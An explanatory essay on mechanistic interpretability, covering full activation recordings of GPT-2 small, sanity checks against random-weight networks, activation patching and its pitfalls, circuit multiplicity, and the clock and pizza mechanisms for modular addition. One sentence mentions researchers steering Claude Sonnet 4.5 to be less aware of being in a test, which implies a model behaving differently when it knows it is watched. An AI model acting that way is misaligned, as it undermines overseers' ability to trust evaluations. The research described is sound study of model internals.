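An image classifier also has fewer distinct neurons than its size suggests, because it reuses the same weights at every position in the picture. Olah estimates that the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the equivalent part of InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors, has about 1,000, few enough for one person to look at individually. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but they have so many distinct neurons that this advantage is mostly lost.

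Interpretability researchers can all study the same individual network, and this is the advantage that matters most for normal science. Two neuroscientists who work on mice have different mice, and they lose a neuron for good when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Olah and his collaborators all knew neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector. When a colleague at another institution posted an image made with the network, Olah could tell by eye which neurons the colleague had used. Researchers now share language models in the same way. Neuronpedia, an online library of features, has sparse autoencoders that OpenAI, Apollo Research, the researcher Joseph Bloom and others made for the same small model. If two of these groups disagree about a feature, they can run the same sentence through the same network.

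### Everything GPT-2 small computes for ten tokens

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lists the model's standard settings as 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer also has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the model's activation vectors, according to Modular's *Step 01*, a tutorial on building GPT-2. With a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens, these settings imply 124,439,808 weights, which take up about half a gigabyte.

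For every token the network keeps a running vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the sum of one learned vector for the token and another for its position, and each layer then adds to it twice. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on an influential paper from Anthropic, gives the equations. For the first layer they are:

*x*₁ = *x*₀ + Σ *h*(*x*₀)

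*x*₂ = *x*₁ + *m*(*x*₁)

Here *x*₀ is the starting vector, the sum runs over the layer's 12 heads *h*, and *m* is the contribution of its neurons. The next layer starts from *x*₂. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. (The equations leave out a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies each time a part reads the vector.)

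Every part only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the starting one plus the contributions of 144 heads and 12 sets of neurons. A researcher can ask how much each contribution raised the score of a particular word.

The table shows what can be recorded for a ten-token prompt. An attention head can draw on the current token and any earlier one, so it has one option at the first token, two at the second, and 55 in total across all ten.

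| Recorded | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Running vector, at the start and after each of 24 additions | 25 × 768 × 10 | 192,000 |
| Neurons | 12 × 3,072 × 10 | 368,640 |
| How much each head draws on each token | 144 × 55 | 7,920 |
| Scores for the next token | 50,257 × 10 | 502,570 |

That makes 1,071,130 numbers, or about four megabytes. The table omits some intermediate steps inside the heads, but a researcher can record those too. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes software that attaches a hook to every notable activation so the user can read or change it.

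This record is complete, but only for one prompt. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, so researchers have to choose which ones to study, and their choice can mislead them. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study of BERT, an older language model from Google. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron, but on a different dataset the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence.

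The weights are also only the final result of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI has to study how training produces a model as well as the finished model. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image, which once seemed a promising way to interpret a classifier. Later studies found that such neurons harmed the network's performance and were left over from early training. Even a complete record of the finished network would not have shown where they came from. Learning that requires copies of the network saved during training, which the developers of some open models publish.

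### Recording every transistor in a chip

Ba (2025) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists have much better recordings than they used to, but still have no theory of how brains produce intelligent behaviour. Perhaps the recordings are not complete enough yet. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would take to understand a network if we already knew every connection, the activity of every neuron and its full training history. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something similar on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*.

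Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording ran the simulation while it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. They could read the state of every transistor and wire. They also knew how the chip works, because engineers had designed it. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers.

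The researchers first disabled transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games from starting. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, but a careless researcher might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

Next they looked for transistors whose switching tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. A few tracked it closely, but none had anything directly to do with brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence each other correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in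 six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain. They concede that a brain is not a processor, that they applied the methods naively, and that starting up three games uses only a narrow range of what the chip can do. They write that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often do something like this. To study how a language model continues a repeated phrase, they can give it the same random string of words twice, so that only the repetition helps it predict the next word.

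The study gives more reason to worry about discovering explanations than about testing them. Jonas and Kording thought that a guess about the right structure would be fairly easy to test, and that the hard part was finding it among so many possible models. Complete recordings don't remove that difficulty, and they don't show which of the recorded information matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent grammatical properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. A probe will find such a property in the activations whether or not the model uses it.

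Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on systems that people already understand. Lindsay (2022) proposes using artificial networks for this in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. If neuroscientists take up the idea, the borrowing that Sharkey described will start to go both ways.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers who study artificial networks have a control that neuroscientists lack. They can take a network's architecture and fill it with random weights. A method for finding out what a network has learned should give clearly different results on the random network and the trained one.

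Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a label such as "bird". The computer calculates this by working backwards through the classifier's layers. A variant called guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero along the way.

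The team randomised trained classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output. The gradient maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same even after the classifier had lost everything it had learned. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. With a third method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised, so anyone judging the maps by eye could have missed that the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original ones.

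*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result depends on the task. Its test images contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so they do sometimes depend on the model. But a user who has only ordinary photographs can't easily tell when to trust the method.

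Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions with random weights. A separate language model then described a sample of the dictionary entries, and the researchers tested whether each description was good enough to identify the words that activated the entry. This is a standard way to measure how interpretable a dictionary is.

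In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could at least detect the absence of any pattern, since the score fell almost to chance when the researchers gave a trained model random noise in place of each word. The overlap may be partly because text already has plenty of structure, and a random network passes much of it on. An entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe, but it shows nothing about what the model learned.

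Training did affect the recordings. In the later layers of trained models, entries responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract features, while in random models they still responded to only one word or a few. The standard score didn't reflect this difference, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the opposite experiment, in which the researchers kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random. Under the mildest of three restrictions, every direction in the dictionary had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of precise edits to the model, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Scores this close are poor evidence that the normal dictionaries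 contain the network's true features. The restricted autoencoders did have room to learn something, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one.

Some newer methods pass the test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in small groups of activation dimensions without training an autoencoder. The researchers repeated their search on three models with random weights and found none of the 175 target features in two of them. In the third, Mistral 7B, 11 of the 175 passed the threshold, and a search without a list of targets found one candidate, whose words had nothing in common.

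Researchers with full access to networks still trusted methods whose results hardly depended on what a network had learned, but that access made the mistake easy to expose. Heap and colleagues, a university group, could do it with public models whose original untrained weights are also available. Being able to record networks in full has helped researchers correct errors more than it has helped them agree on what counts as an explanation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes access to language models as unparalleled but still calls interpretability pre-paradigmatic (Kuhn's term), because researchers don't agree on an overall framework.

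### Whether a full record has a short explanation

The AI Frontiers essay objects that even a perfect method might find nothing a person could understand. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

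*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) had already made a fuller version of this argument. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses. Nobody has found a short list for Go, and however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information. Much of what people know is also arbitrary detail that no general principle implies, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A gas has a short description because its atoms are interchangeable, so temperature can stand in for billions of them, but the units of a trained network are not interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn, since the code that trains one can be under a hundred lines long.

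In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to pessimists that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that biologists made great progress with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can run as many controlled experiments as their computers allow.

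These are good reasons to expect networks to be easier to study than cells, but they don't show that a short explanation exists. People wrote the training code, which then produced the weights, so Potts's word "built" applies much better to the code than to the weights.

One explanation doesn't have to cover the whole model. Biologists understand cells through thousands of shared explanations of separate mechanisms, many with known exceptions. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to know why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, they needed to find the cause of that behaviour and could ignore what the model knew about unrelated subjects. Kuhn described normal scientists as working on problems of about this size.

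The objection has more force against a promise that a model will never do something dangerous, because that promise has to cover rare cases. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* suggests that, in the worst case, researchers could get around the limits of human memory by automating the steps a person takes to understand a network. The author thinks there is a very good chance that this would become cheap enough to use on the largest models. The result might be an explanation too long for anyone to read in full, which people would have to consult like a reference work.

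Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers about the right level of description. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This needs the same access to activations as the search for circuits, so both approaches depend on an object that researchers can record.

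### Who can make the recordings

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GPT-2, Pythia or Google's Gemma and record all its weights and activations. The developers of the strongest closed models sell the output but keep the weights private, so mostly only their own staff can see the activations. For example, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to its own Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied them to its own GPT-4. In 2025 Goodfire guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, concentrated in a few companies and academic laboratories.

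Olah's point about studying the same individual therefore holds for open models and mostly fails for closed ones. For example, the outsiders who tested Anthropic's Jacobian lens on GPT-2 couldn't repeat their test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could try larger open models, but that wouldn't settle what happens inside Claude.

Outsiders also usually lack a closed model's training history. Even if a company published a complete recording of a mechanism, outsiders could not check whether it was left over from early training, like the single-class neurons that Biderman and colleagues describe.

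## Experiments that change the inside of a network

To find out whether a network uses a property that appears in its activations, researchers change one part of the network while it runs and see how the output changes. They can repeat this as often as they like.

### Activation patching on one sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name higher than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

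Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. The two runs need prompts that differ only in the detail under study. Here, the second prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". A common measure of the output is the network's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

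1. Clean run. The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves its activations.
2. Corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on the second sentence and notes the output.
3. Patched run. The researcher runs the second sentence again, but swaps in one attention head's saved output from the clean run. The later layers then compute their results from the swapped value.

The normalised effect of the patch is:

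(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the measure is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.8. An effect of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean it fully restored the original answer. Here, a single head's output is almost enough to make the model answer as if it had read the first sentence.

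Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from clean to corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and patching from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary. If two heads carry the same information, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

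Wang and colleagues used a refined version that changes only what a head passes to particular later parts of the network. They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers neutralised all the other heads, the right name kept 87% of its average lead.

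The explanation also implies that a second "Mary" should cause errors, because the model is supposed to find the answer by detecting a repeated name. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

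### The cost of testing every head

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately on one pair of sentences takes 146 runs (one clean, one corrupted and 144 patched). Testing them on 500 pairs takes 73,000 runs.

These runs still take little computing time. Each run on the 14-token sentence takes about 3.5 billion arithmetic operations, or roughly two per weight per token. A graphics card that does 10 trillion operations a second could finish all 73,000 runs in about 25 seconds at full speed. Real experiments run more slowly, but a student with one gaming card could easily finish the same day.

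The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the model and the number of parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of a language model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each activation would need its own run to test.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The clean and corrupted runs show how much each activation differs between the two prompts. The computer then works backwards through the network once to find the gradient for each activation, just as it finds one for each pixel in a saliency map. Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

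estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

If an activation differs by 0.5 and the gradient is 4, the estimated effect is 2. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts the network has.

The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, and attention often doesn't. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's share is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). If *s* is 6 in the corrupted run and −6 in the clean run, patching lowers the share from 0.998 to 0.002. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of about 0.0025, so the estimated change is only −12 × 0.0025, or −0.03, and attribution patching would miss an important part of the network.

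Kramár and colleagues fix this error by recomputing the attention shares exactly and estimating only what happens afterwards. They also use the estimates mainly to decide which parts to actually patch. More recent work follows the same plan. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a score that flags doubtful estimates for correction. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 cause 80% of the error, so a few exact tests can remove much of it.

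### Ablation, steering and weight editing

Ablation works without a clean and a corrupted version of each prompt. The simplest kind sets a part's output to zero, but later layers may rely on that output having its usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information about grammar.

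Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations, as Anthropic's researchers did to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being in a test. This shows how the direction can affect the output, but the network may normally use it differently.

Weight editing makes a lasting change to a network. For example, a researcher might look for the layer that stores the Eiffel Tower's location and alter its weights so that the model names another city. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on weights to find the parts responsible for a behaviour. An exact test of every attention head took hundreds to thousands of seconds on gaming graphics cards, while a gradient estimate took a few seconds. About two-thirds of the top 20 heads were the same in both.

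### Why cheap experiments suit normal science

Normal science needs a supply of problems small enough to finish. Activation patching provides such problems, because a researcher can pick any behaviour with a one-word answer, write pairs of prompts and look for the parts of the network responsible. Researchers have done this for comparing numbers, doing simple arithmetic and completing the documentation of Python code.

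The indirect-object task has become an exemplar. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused it partly because a one-token answer is easy to score and partly because earlier results were available for comparison. Critics of activation patching use the same task, so they can check their results against a well-known circuit.

Easy experiments can also refute a guess quickly. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, they found that other heads took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with spare parts. Eight months later, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, though it might still contribute in GPT-2.

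*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) says that interpretability research can be done with fewer resources than many other fields require. An experiment with human judges, for instance, needs people for every trial. Evaluations can also take few resources to repeat, but an evaluator who changes only the prompt learns how the behaviour changed, not which part of the model was responsible.

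These advantages matter only if the results depend on the network more than on the researcher's choices.

### Different corrupted prompts find different heads

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two common ways to corrupt the indirect-object sentences. One swaps the second "John" for "Mary". The other keeps the word but adds random noise to the vector that represents it. Zhang and Nanda patched every head on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

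The table shows how many of the main heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit each method found when the measure was the probability of the right name. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Induction heads are part of the mechanism that continues repeated phrases, and here they help detect the repeated name.

| Type of head | In the circuit | Found by swapping the name | Found by adding noise |
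|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads that detect a repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads that turn attention away from it | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found a different six of the 13 heads. When the names in the first half of the sentence were corrupted instead, almost every technique found all three name movers.

Zhang and Nanda think noise is the worse choice, because it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. On normal sentences the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other, so the noise disturbed the mechanism as well as removing information.

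The results also depend on how the effect is measured. After the swap, the probability of "Mary" was already down to about 0.03, so a head that normally works against the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03, which barely passes the threshold for detection. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two negative name movers, while measuring the difference between the two names' scores found both.

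Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words and measuring the difference in scores. Normal science needs shared standards like this, but their recommendation did not settle how to test a whole circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor details of the ablation could change a circuit's score for reproducing the model's behaviour by a lot.

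### Later parts compensate for an ablated one

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the lead for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the same job. A researcher relying on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single heads in several model families. They calculated how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token, then ablated the head to see how far the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts of the network made up the other 0.3.

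Compensation was common but usually incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts and sometimes left the model with a higher score than before. Before computing the final scores, the model divides its running vector by a measure of the vector's size. This step had seemed a minor technical detail, but it produced perhaps 30% of the compensation. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the division magnifies what all the other parts contribute.

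Self-repair is a problem for ablation, but Kuhn would probably have considered it a good puzzle, because researchers discovered it by ablation and can measure it with the same tools.

### Patching a direction the network doesn't use

A head or layer usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction in its activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network that copies its input through three hidden units.

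The first unit receives the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but it connects to the output with a weight of 2. The third receives the input and passes it unchanged to the output. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

Now suppose a researcher patches from the second input into the first along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The inputs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. The patch splits that difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. This direction appears to be where the network stores its input, but in normal use neither unit affects the output.

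The researchers found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used an optimiser to search one layer's neurons for a direction that would make the model answer as if the two names were swapped. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this layer, and patching all its neurons slightly increased the right name's lead over the other. But patching the single direction cut that lead by 46.7%. After the researchers removed the component of the direction that could not affect later layers, patching the rest cut the lead by only 13.5%.

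A direction in the running vector passed the same test. It removed 140.7% of the lead, enough to put the wrong name ahead on average, and still removed 127.5% after the correction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, published two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They applied the test to the three-unit network and found that the third unit also fails it, even though that unit does carry the input. Without the component that can't affect the output, patching this unit's direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

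That figure depends on leaving the rest of the direction at its reduced length. If the rest is scaled back up to length 1, the output reaches 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the two roles. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different parts of the model.

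The groups also disagreed about what to measure. The direction in GPT-2's neurons changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues often get figures near 85% in their own work, and they took the low figure to mean that the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts often share a job, so a part that accounts for half the lead is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

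The dispute matters for weight editing because Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is nearly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. This could explain an earlier finding that researchers can change a fact the model recalls by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

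Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would pick out a single explanation even if researchers could try every candidate. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for each of the two input pairs that give 1.

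They found 85 different circuits inside the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 interpretations in total. Interventions didn't identify a single algorithm either. The team looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effect expected under one of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

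XOR is an extreme case because its four possible inputs offer few chances to tell two explanations apart. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, but larger networks had more. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Researchers don't know whether the problem is as bad in language models, where they can't list every candidate explanation.

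Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the aim is to predict and control behaviour. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison works only for circuits that produce the same outputs on new inputs as well as on the ones already tested.

### Whether two searches find the same circuit

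Researchers now often find circuits with automated searches, which rank the connections between parts of a network and keep the most important ones. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the search settings. He studied only GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, used the software library released by Miller and colleagues, and took every setting from published work. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit.

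Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement about how large it was and which layers it mostly used. Pairs of circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Much of this variation comes from differences in circuit size. Roughly a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, so many pairs could not have overlapped much. When Mahale compared only the layers used by circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed, compared with 38% for random circuits. This comparison is fairer, and 27% is still high for the field's best-studied example.

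*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The team extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared kept at least 99% of the performance. The team also trained small networks to use two different mechanisms and confirmed that its tests could detect the difference.

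Mahale's circuits don't seem to be interchangeable in this way. Versions of one mechanism should get the same prompts right, but the agreement between these circuits was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both results may be correct, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and Mahale varied it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides some support for this by comparing two search methods on six tasks and five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. With that method, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit.

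Even the same method does not always give the same result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing some examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1 after repeating a search with different samples of prompts.

### Whether fast experiments bring agreement

Fast experiments have led researchers to agree on particular effects. Several groups have found self-repair in different models, and researchers broadly know which corrupted prompts and measures to be careful with. The experiments have also led more people to check results. Nanda was an author of the early studies of corrupted prompts, single-head self-repair and misleading directions, but the doubts about circuits in 2025 and 2026 came mostly from university groups in France, Germany and the United States,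 and Mahale published alone.

These experiments haven't brought agreement about what a circuit is. Searches that take little compute may even make agreement harder, since every defensible combination of settings produces another candidate circuit. Early researchers who argued over whether electricity was one fluid or two could set the question aside because both theories fitted their experiments. Interpretability researchers can't set aside the choice between circuits when those circuits succeed on different prompts.

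Some of the trouble comes from researchers' habits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that researchers rarely report how uncertain a circuit is. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating each search and keeping only the connections that recur. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines, and describe two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about one mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right.

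With better habits, researchers could tell which circuits are stable, but a search method can find the same wrong circuit every time. To find out which methods are right, researchers need to test them on networks whose mechanisms are already known.

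## Small models whose answer is known

Researchers can arrange to know something about a network before they look inside it. They can train it on a task simple enough that mathematicians understand how to solve it, invent the training data and so choose which features it contains, or write a program and convert it into weights. All three approaches provide ground truth, an answer known independently of the method being tested, but only converting a program into weights determines in advance which mechanism the network uses.

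### Adding by rotation

The best-known simple task is modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with a sum of 113 counting as 0. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

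The team found that the network turns numbers into angles. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same for *b*, then adds the two angles with the standard formulas:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally it rotates back by each candidate answer *c* to get a score:

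cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores cos(0°) = 1, while 2 scores cos(30°) ≈ 0.87 and 7 scores cos(180°) = −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network separates them by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be 1.4 and the right answer's would be 5.

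Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula that used a single frequency, and replacing them with that formula raised the network's error by only 3%. The network performed much worse when any of the five frequencies was removed from its output, but removing everything else reduced the error by 70%, so the parts that the explanation leaves out were mostly noise.

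The explanation also helped with the puzzle of grokking, because it let the team measure how much of the rotation mechanism existed at each stage of training. They found that it formed gradually, long before performance on new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers.

Modular addition became an exemplar that other researchers could extend. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a simpler network whose weights can be derived mathematically. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric formulas in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

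### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can know the task without knowing which method a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 and found that some used the rotation method (the "clock") while others used a different one (the "pizza").

A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza it falls in. The two methods produce different scores:

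clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, so a pizza network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Using several circles partly compensates for this, because numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate when the researchers left it with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

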